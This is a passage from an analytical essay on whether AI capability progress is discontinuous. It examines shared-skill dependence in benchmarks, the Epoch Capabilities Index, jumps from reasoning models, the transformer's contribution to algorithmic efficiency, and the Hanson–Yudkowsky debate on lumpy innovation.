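| Optimization | 27.9 | 33.6 | 5.7 |
| Professional work | 38.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Formal mathematics | 40.8 | 50.0 | 9.2 |
| Games | 29.0 | 39.1 | 10.1 |
| All 134 tasks | 39.3 | 48.4 | 9.1 |

Every family improved by between 6 and 11 points. GPT-5.5 passed GPT-5.4's twelve-hour score in less than four hours. Technical interruptions held GPT-5.4 back somewhat in the later hours, so part of the gap may be unrelated to ability, but GPT-5.5 was already seven points ahead after two hours.

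A gain of nine points on release day is not necessarily a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because earlier progress was also fast. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, the ByteDance team measured how much each model improved in two hours. Among leading models released since September 2025, this improvement doubled about every three months. Seven weeks is about half the doubling time, so GPT-5.5 may have been on trend. But the trend covers less than a year, which is too short to show how often larger breaks occur.

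EdgeBench therefore confirms that unrelated leaps average out, which nobody seriously disputed, but it offers little evidence about whether leaps in AI development are unrelated.

### When many tasks wait on one skill

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each worth one point, and each task requires its own special skill. If developers acquire ten of these skills every year and nothing else is needed, the average rises by ten points a year.

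Now suppose that 60 of the tasks also require one shared skill, such as keeping track of a long plan. Each year the developers still acquire ten special skills, six of them for tasks in this group. But until they acquire the shared skill, only the other four raise the score. In the third column of the table below, they acquire the shared skill all at once at the end of year 7. In the fourth, it becomes gradually more reliable between years 4 and 8.

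| Time | No shared skill needed | Shared skill arrives at once | Shared skill improves gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Year 4 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Year 6 | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| Just before the end of year 7 | 70 | 28 | 59.5 |
| Just after the end of year 7 | 70 | 70 | 59.5 |
| Year 8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Year 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the third column, the average jumps from 28 to 70. It had been rising by four points a year, so the 42-point jump equals ten and a half years of progress, just enough for AI Impacts to record it. Every special skill arrived on schedule, and the developers added only one at a time.

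The size of the leap depends on how many tasks are missing only the shared skill when it arrives. If it had arrived at the end of year 1, only six tasks would have been in that position, and the leap would have equalled a year and a half of progress. A shared skill therefore has to come late to cause a large leap. The dependence between skills that Liu and colleagues found doesn't automatically produce jumps, because models learn basic skills such as copying text very early, when they still lack other skills required for most of the tasks that build on them.

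It also has to come suddenly. In the fourth column, the average rises by 16 points a year for four years, four times the earlier rate, but never leaps in a single day. Developers have good reason to push AI towards this column, because even an unreliable version of a missing skill is worth a lot if most of a benchmark, or most of what customers want, depends on it. Companies will therefore probably release partial versions early. Someone who expects a leap needs to explain why partial versions would be nearly useless. Zhao's experiments suggest one possible reason, since individual training runs tended either to learn a skill or to miss it.

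MMLU may be a real case of many questions depending on one skill. It has 15,908 questions, enough that sudden gains on individual questions should average out. Yet Ganguli and colleagues report that every version of DeepMind's model Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Zhao and colleagues trace sudden improvement on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. Until a model can match its knowledge of history or chemistry to the right option, that knowledge doesn't raise its score. If this also explains Gopher's result, one modest skill let the model use knowledge that had already built up across thousands of questions. But the gap between 6 billion and 280 billion parameters is wide enough that the score could have risen gradually in between.

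The same case shows why benchmark scores can jump even when loss falls smoothly. Loss weights each skill by how often it helps predict ordinary text, so the ability to answer multiple-choice questions has little effect on loss, even though every MMLU question depends on it.

Such a leap cannot be predicted from a smooth record. In the third column, a straight line fits the first seven years with an R² of 1, then misses by 42 points. The reasons the AI model fails would be more informative. If most of 60 failed tasks fail at the same step, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's attacks on ciphers did at the coding stage, gaining one skill may bring a large improvement, whereas no single discovery will solve all 60 if each fails for a different reason.

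## Reasoning models in 2024: one change that moved many benchmarks

Working through a long problem step by step is a good candidate for a skill that many tasks depend on. Competition mathematics, programming and science questions all seem to need it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train these language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the models learn to write out long intermediate steps before answering. If a single advance can sharply raise the average score across many benchmarks, this one should have done so.

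### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A plain average of benchmark scores doesn't work for comparing models over several years. Once every new model scores near 100% on an old benchmark, that benchmark no longer shows which is better, and old models score zero on the new benchmarks. Most models have also taken only a few of the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses these problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses statistical methods from human exams.

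In item response theory, the chance that model i solves item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the item separates models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a_j is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. If a_j is 3, a model succeeds 95% of the time at one unit above and 5% at one unit below. A sharp item therefore distinguishes models very well within a narrow range of ability and hardly at all outside it.

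For the ECI, each benchmark is a single item, and the model's score on it replaces the chance of success. A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and sharpness values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

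The equation does not fix the zero point or the size of a unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every a_j. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 by convention. It refits the index as new results come in, so a model's score can differ by a point or so between publications.

The ECI is a fairer test of jumps than most benchmarks because it has no maximum score that could hide a large jump. Its fit also uses no release dates, so a smooth rise in scores over time would not be an artifact of the method.

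### The common factor

A single number for ability makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and also found that scores were strongly positively correlated, as they are on human intelligence tests.

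Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, the first component, captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or completing office tasks but poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

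Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 should not be used in the averaging formula, because the formula requires the correlation between gains over some period, and Epoch's figure compares the levels of models released at different times. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, cars and telephones have both improved since 1950, but that is no reason to expect the next advance in engines to improve telephones. If 0.68 were the right figure for the formula, an average over many benchmarks would have 82% of the spread of a single one, so averaging would smooth out little.

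Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, performance depends on many separate abilities that each take their own work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. A single discovery could raise the whole average in the deep world, while the average would rise smoothly in the contingent world, however strongly the scores were correlated.

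Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not also produce exceptional mathematics. Epoch thinks the money developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. Later models are uneven in similar ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI overall and 170 on its mathematics benchmarks. On software engineering it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 167 despite having a lower overall score.

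### Eight curves and four measures

Reasoning models allow a more direct test because the date of the change in method is known. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in four measures. Two were the ECI and the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch built the other two measures, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

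Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others were a line with a bend, four smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This makes it harder for a flexible curve to score well just by fitting past data closely.

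The pair of unconnected lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well on each measure, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it jumped.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best, with no sign of a break. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break might be hard to see.

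The three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hardest on these subjects, and a computer can check the answers, which reinforcement learning requires. Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Similarly, in cryptography, Wang's method worked on the hash functions that shared the structure it exploited, but not on SHA-2. For reasoning models, the shared feature may be a checkable answer. If so, reasoning training improved performance on a large group of tasks, but not on everything people mean by AI capability.

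### One change or several

Calling this a single advance is a simplification. In the same few months, developers also relied more on reinforcement learning and let models use much more computation on each answer. Epoch cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of reasoning itself.

Pairs of closely related models help a little. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as V3, which answers directly. By Epoch AI's estimates, the extra training took about 18% more computation. Alibaba and Google released similar pairs, and Epoch AI gives these scores:

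| Answers directly | ECI | Reasons at length | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba gained roughly six points from the change without a new generation of pretraining. Google gained very little at first, although the range for its December model is more than 12 points wide. So the new method could raise an aggregate score quickly, but the size of the gain depended on how well a company carried it out. The reasoning versions were trained differently and also spend more computation on each answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

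### How large the jump was

The best model in Epoch's list before September 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, with 130.0 points. o1-mini, released twelve weeks later, scored 136.6. Epoch puts the trend for models without reasoning at 6 points a year, so the gain of 6.6 points equals about 1.1 years of progress. AI Impacts would subtract the twelve weeks, leaving 0.9 years, far below its ten-year threshold.

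The 90% range for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no range because its score is fixed by convention. At 6 points a year, the gain therefore equaled 0.5 to 1.3 years of progress.

The estimate depends more on which earlier rate is used than on this uncertainty. Five of the ten models behind the 6-point trend came out after o1-mini, so that trend partly reflects later progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top score rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's gain equals 2.2 years of progress, or 2.0 after subtracting the twelve weeks.

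One could also argue that o1-mini was a small first version and that the advance arrived with the full o1 in December 2024. o1 scored 142.7, 12.7 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet six months earlier. Even at the slower rate of 3 points a year, this is a jump of 3.7 years. To clear the ten-year threshold at that rate, o1-mini would have needed to score about 161, which no model in Epoch's list reached until April 2026. At 6 points a year, it would have needed 191.

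Models without reasoning also kept improving for a while, so the lead can also be measured by how long they took to catch up. GPT-4.5, the last model Epoch counts in this group, scored 137.6 in February 2025. The older approach had therefore taken five and a half months to catch up with o1-mini, although the two models' ranges overlap and GPT-4.5 may have benefited from what OpenAI had learned in the meantime.

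### A step or a bend

Another analysis by Epoch, with data up to December 2025, dates the acceleration to April 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. The top score rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards. The 90% ranges are 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate, 13 to 18 for the later rate, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. The date could be anywhere from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even the latest possible date is before the release of o1-mini.

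Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Their method deserves some suspicion, because it reported an acceleration 38% of the time when they ran it on simulated data that contained none.

Epoch's estimate that AI progress sped up in April 2024 comes from fitting two lines that have to meet, so it can include a bend but not a step. Fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning allows a step. On 12 September 2024, the line for models without reasoning stood at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models at 137.3, a step of 4.7 points. The reasoning line is steeper, and if extended backwards it crosses the other in early February 2024. A method that allows only a bend will therefore turn a step in September into a bend several months earlier, even if nothing unusual happened in those months.

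The fit with a bend shows faster growth but no discontinuity, while the fit with a step shows a discontinuity equal to roughly nine months of progress at 6 points a year. The size of the jump depends on the choice of curve, just as the size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depended on the curve drawn through the earlier ships.

Either way, the faster trend soon mattered more than the step. By June 2026 the line for reasoning models had reached 162, about 18 points above where the old trend would have been. The original step accounts for about a quarter of that gap. The rest accumulated as companies improved the method, with o1 in December 2024, o3 in April 2025 and many models since. In terms of the imaginary benchmark where 60 tasks depended on one skill, this looks more like the skill gradually becoming reliable than appearing all at once.

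### GPT-4, Claude Mythos Preview and the models of late 2026

On Epoch's extended data, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. That gain of 7.2 points is slightly less than the trend of 8.3 points a year, so there was no jump, although many people remember GPT-4 as a larger leap than o1.

This evidence is weak because scores from those years rest on few benchmarks. The 90% ranges are 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. The data begin only in December 2021, so the trend before GPT-4 is too short to measure without including GPT-4 itself. Even with the lowest plausible score for GPT-3.5 and the highest for GPT-4, the gain would be 28 points, a jump of about 2.4 years, which is far less than ten.

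Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Even so, GPT-4 may not have been ahead of the trend, because the leading companies release their best models at different times.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the attack on HAWK, is missing from Epoch's table. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index, partly from internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier, though the slope Anthropic reports implies a gain of about 11. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by 15.7 points a year. At that rate, the jump equals four to seven months of progress beyond the two months between the models. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos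 Preview was announced, was back on the old trend.

| New model and earlier best | Gain in points | Earlier rate per year | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | 7.2 | 8.3 | none |
| o1-mini over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 3 to 6 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| o1 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.7 | 3 to 6 | 1.6 to 3.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview over Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 to 11 | 15.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro over GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.2 | 14 | 0.1 |

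The jumps in the last column already exclude the time between the two releases. The row for Mythos Preview compares it only with other Anthropic models.

More recent models have stayed close to the line. Epoch's September fit used data up to 1 September 2026, so it does not include GPT-6 Astra. Extended to late September, the line reaches 166, which matches GPT-6 Astra's score. Its two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Whatever allowed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to solve famous mathematical problems in 2026 did not produce a break in this index.

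The ten-year threshold has also become very hard to meet. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points, but only 108 points separate the weakest model in Epoch's list from the strongest. AI Impacts would not record a model that was two years ahead of all others, even if its release had enormous consequences.

### Whether a point is always the same size

All these calculations divide points by points per year, which assumes that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says it does, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has equal units.

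Exam scores don't have equal units as a thermometer does, where 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as 30 to 40. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

The S-shaped curve in the equation determines the spacing of ECI scores. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a sharpness of 1. On the curve, the first gap is one unit of ability and the second is two. If ability rose in a straight line with the score, the second gap would be about 1.65 times the first. The data give little reason to prefer either assumption. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis points out that it fitted about as well as the S-curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

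Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, because a different curve would change individual gaps but not the broad picture. A more serious problem is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. From 2024 on, researchers released many new tests, mostly of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that these are about 1.5 times as sharp as older benchmarks, or twice as sharp without a correction that Epoch applies. If the index has shifted towards what reasoning models do best, steady progress could look like an acceleration.

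This explanation also fits some of the other results. WeirdML, a single, less sharp benchmark, shows no break. METR's time horizon does show one, but METR's test suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, which Lewis thinks separate models more sharply. Progress speeds up at about the point where the two sets meet. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other.

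Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be better at distinguishing between AI models, in which case the statistical model correctly allows for this. Or the older ones may only look worse at it because most of the AI models tested are recent and score near the top. Refitting the index on a fixed set of benchmarks would be one check, but Lewis expects it to leave so little data that even a real break could disappear.

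Better statistics would not fully solve the problem. If Epoch used only equally sharp benchmarks, a point would always mean the same change in the odds of a right answer, just as a point in chess ratings always means the same change in the odds of winning. But the score would still measure success at answering benchmark questions, and it would remain unknown how that relates to ability at mathematics or at a job.

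This objection most weakens the claim that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast, because that claim compares slopes on different parts of the scale. It also weakens claims about the exact size of each step. On Ho and colleagues' index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the later one. If their impression is right, the finding that GPT-4 was no jump may be an artefact of the scale.

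Conclusions about order and dates are much more reliable, because they don't depend on how much each point is worth. o1-mini scored higher than every model before it, models without reasoning took five and a half months to catch up, and GPT-4 led for about a year. It is also fairly safe to conclude that o1-mini was not a ten-year jump. For it to be one, each point between 130 and 137 would have to be worth five to nine times as much as a point just below 130. The tilt Lewis suspects is much smaller and would have made the jump look larger than it was.

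It is unclear how far a step in the index corresponds to a step in something people care about. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A later model may meet it after an ordinary gain of two or three points, which would not stand out in the index.

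## The transformer: how much progress came from a few large ideas

Epoch's index starts in December 2021, too late to show the effect of the transformer, the kind of neural network that nearly all the models in it use. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017. It has since spread to more tasks than any other single idea in recent AI, so it is a good case for checking whether AI methods advance in many small steps or a few large ones.

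### What changed in 2017

Most language systems before then were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. Each update needs the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot process the words of a sentence at the same time, however many processors it has. Information about the first word of a fifty-word sentence also has to survive 49 updates before it can affect how the network reads the last word.

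Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, let every word draw on every other word directly. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query by every word's key to score how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, the result is

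softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here softmax turns scores into weights, and d is the length of a query. Without the division by √d, longer queries would produce larger scores, and nearly all the weight would go to one word. With attention, any two words are a single step apart, and a computer can process all the words at once. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sentence's length, but for ordinary sentences this still took less computation than recurrence.

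Attention already existed as an attachment to recurrent networks. The new idea was that a network could do without the recurrence.

The first transformers translated well, but their saving in computation was more impressive. On English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4. On English-to-French, the smaller transformer did worse than several older systems. On German, however, it beat every earlier system after 3.3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations of training. The best earlier single model had needed six times as many operations, and the best combination 23 times as many.

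### From translation to proteins

Very little in this design is specific to language. The network takes a sequence of lists of numbers, with a marker for each position, so it can work on anything people can split into a sequence.

The transformer still took years to spread. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, set records on eleven tests of language understanding, but *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that it needed separate training for each task and could not write a coherent paragraph. In 2020, GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples. That October, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. The transformer matched the best image-recognition networks if it had first trained on a large amount of data. A month later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which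 also relies on attention, won the main contest in predicting protein structures. OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model trained on computer code, followed in 2021.

The transformer took about four years to spread across translation, images, proteins and code, while the attack on SIKE reached every version of SIDH in twelve days. For each new field, somebody had to work out how to split up the data and then collect enough of it. An average of performance across these fields would therefore show several separate rises instead of one leap.

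### A smooth trend by assumption

For a while, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress could not show how much the transformer had contributed compared with everything else. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

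The steady rate of improvement is an assumption built into the paper's main equation. The equation treats a model as if its size and its training data had each been multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year, so it fits a smooth curve to the data whether progress came from many small ideas or one large one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual ideas behind the total, which the 2024 estimate put at a factor of 22,000. They first ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time and measure how much more computation the model needs. Most of the well-known refinements to the transformer saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, since multiplying them together, including the one from replacing a recurrent network, would give a factor of 21.7, but the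 combined changes saved only a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

The team then trained transformers and recurrent networks of several sizes and found that the gap between them widens with scale. The reducible part of the prediction error falls as a power of the computation C for both, but faster for the transformer. The transformer therefore needs less computation to reach the same error, by a factor that grows with scale. If the error is proportional to C^−α for the recurrent network and C^−β for the transformer, with β larger than α, this factor is proportional to C^(1−α/β), where C is the recurrent network's computation. It was about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one, and extrapolating gives roughly 77 for the larger models of 2017.

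A second idea also mattered more at scale. A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more training text. Influential advice from OpenAI in 2020 favoured larger models, but DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed in 2022 that size and data should grow together. The two recommendations are nearly the same for small budgets but differ more as budgets grow.

| Source of the saving at 2023 scale | Factor | Share of the logarithmic total |
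|---|---|---|
| Replacing recurrent networks with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. If many small improvements account for the difference, the transformer's share drops to 59%, which is still very large for one idea.

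These results also explain how one idea can look like a steady series of new ones. In the team's extrapolation, the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows by 63% a year simply because developers use about four times as much computation each year as the year before. Even if nobody has a new idea, comparing each year's models with an old recurrent network will therefore show rapid algorithmic progress, while comparing them with an ordinary transformer will show none.

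### The transformer in years of progress

AI Impacts' method can give a rough estimate of the jump's size. The eight-month halving time includes the transformer's own contribution, so as a baseline it overstates how fast progress would have been without it. If the transformer accounts for 59% of the progress, all other ideas together halved the required computation only about every 19 months.

| What the transformer of 2017 replaced | Saving | Years at one halving per 8 months | Years at one halving per 19 months |
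|---|---|---|---|
| Best single translation model | 6-fold | 2 | 4 |
| Best combination of translation models | 23-fold | 3 | 7 |
| Plain recurrent network (extrapolated) | 77-fold | 4 | 10 |

Only the most favourable choice in both respects reaches the ten-year threshold. The last row compares the transformer with a fairly basic recurrent network instead of its strongest rival, and the second compares it with a wasteful way of using computation. The first row is probably the fairest, although it doesn't account for the transformer's better translations. All three rows cover only language, so the jump would have been smaller in an average over many fields.

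### Replies and later studies

Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, accepts much of this in a reply for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold per year, the later design would have to be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe of two designs that look so similar. But Ho points out that Gundlach's team extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, from experiments with at most 10^18 training operations to models trained with 10^23. Nobody knows whether the gap keeps widening at the same rate over that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are sensitive to the measured exponents, and that a better-tuned recurrent network might narrow the gap.

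Ho's other objection is that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which gains from scale cannot explain. Better training data might explain it, as Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models with different combinations of the published model designs and public text collections of successive years from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

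The transformer could still have played a large role, because all the designs Patel and Han tested were transformers, starting with GPT-2. Their result covers only later changes to the design, and it agrees with the ablations that these saved little at small scale. They suspect that the main value of those changes was to keep very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment cannot show. The improvements in data look much more like a series of small steps, such as collecting web pages more widely and filtering them better.

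Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach's team may have understated how much of the progress depends on scale. The team credited mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, with a constant twofold efficiency gain, but two other studies found gains of 7 and 20 times that grow with computation. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought calculates that the efficiency of language models doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled only every 13 months if computation had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations. Even at that fixed scale, almost all of the gain came from the transformer.

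The evidence therefore suggests that progress came from one very large idea, a medium-sized correction and many small improvements. It covers only the efficiency of the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, and leaves out reasoning models, whose gains are hard to express in terms of training computation.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing long before the transformer about whether most of the value of innovation comes from a few big ideas, a question they call "lumpiness". It matters to them because a team that finds a big enough idea might pull far ahead of everybody else.

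Hanson makes the averaging reply in economic terms. In *How Different AGI Software*, a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that a single invention can transform one firm's product but barely changes a nation's growth, because a nation combines the work of many firms. Software with human-level ability at nearly every mental task would have a scope more like a nation's than a product's, so it should improve steadily, with many teams contributing.

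Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Large advances should attract more citations than small ones, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have an unusually unequal distribution of citations. But according to Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), most fields have almost the same distribution once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look the same, and said that data that clearly broke this pattern, or two very large advances in a row, would be a reason to reconsider.

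A few days later, Hanson added to the post that the test has a weakness, because citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it improved efficiency by 20% or 77-fold. Hanson thought this unlikely and asked for evidence that fields differ in lumpiness. Measurements like Gundlach's are a more direct way to get that evidence, because they compare how much each idea achieved instead of how often people cite it. They suggest that language modelling was quite lumpy between 2012 and 2023, but data from one field can't show whether AI is lumpier than other research.

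Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky stressed that the program had a simpler design than its predecessors, reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and was the strongest version so far. If a good general method can replace centuries of specialised human knowledge, Yudkowsky argued, progress need not depend on a whole economy to supply the pieces. Yudkowsky also cited humans, who seem to have gained a huge advantage over chimpanzees across many tasks from an improvement in the brain's basic design.

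Hanson answered that humans may owe that advantage to a one-time change, the ability to accumulate culture. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more addition to computer science's many simple and general tools, such as fast sorting and linear regression, none of which had come close to general intelligence by itself. This is a strong reply about Go, which is a single game, but it works less well for the transformer. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 beat all sorts of specialised programs using a simple standard design and a lot of computation.

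Hanson also replies that a world-changing lead needs several unusual things at once. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) says that very lumpy advances, advances that broadly improve abilities, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader objected that the first two probably go together. The transformer was both lumpy and broad, as this reader would expect, but Google published it, so it gave no single company a lasting monopoly. Yudkowsky's side has the better of the argument so far about how far one idea can reach, but the transformer supports Hanson on whether one team gains a lasting lead from it.

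Even small innovations can move many tasks together if one system performs all the tasks. Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) treats the number of systems as a separate question from the size of innovations. The engineer Eric Drexler had described a future in which many narrow AI services work together. Critics expected unified systems to win because training one system for a whole job tends to work better than assembling one from parts. Hanson thought the critics underestimated how much internal structure large systems need. Since then, developers have gone from training a separate BERT for each task to selling one model for nearly everything. In the averaging formula, this shift raises the correlation between tasks whatever the size of the ideas.

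### Why the effect came later than the idea

Progress can look smooth even when it comes from a large idea. The first transformer gained two points on a translation test, and at small scale its advantage over recurrent networks was less than tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such ideas are also hard to recognise, because a researcher with a small budget sees only a modest improvement.

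The larger gains came only with larger computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. That is fast, but it depends on money, chips and electricity, so the transformer's advantage grew over years as companies bought more chips and electricity.

Copying spreads the effect further, because once a method is public, several companies release their own versions at different times, each improving on the last. This narrows the gaps between companies more than it slows the best model, and it is not automatic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the computation they need to reach the same capability, and concluded that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

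An attack on a cipher usually has none of these delays. The first published version of the attack on SIKE recovered keys from every proposed size, and later versions were only faster. SHA-1 was an exception, because for twelve years the attack on it required too much computation to carry out.

Like the transformer, the attacks on SIKE and HAWK help more at larger scale, because they save more computation on larger keys. But cryptographers had already chosen large keys before anybody found the attacks, so their full advantage applied immediately. When the transformer arrived, the training runs that would benefit most from it did not yet exist.

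An AI idea could resemble a break more closely if somebody found it late, after companies had already built the computers to exploit it. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, the first large one might have cut the computation needed by a factor of several hundred at once, instead of 77 or less. Forethought thinks such a long delay is unlikely, because the idea becomes harder to miss as available computation grows. By 2026 even a badly built transformer would easily beat a recurrent network.

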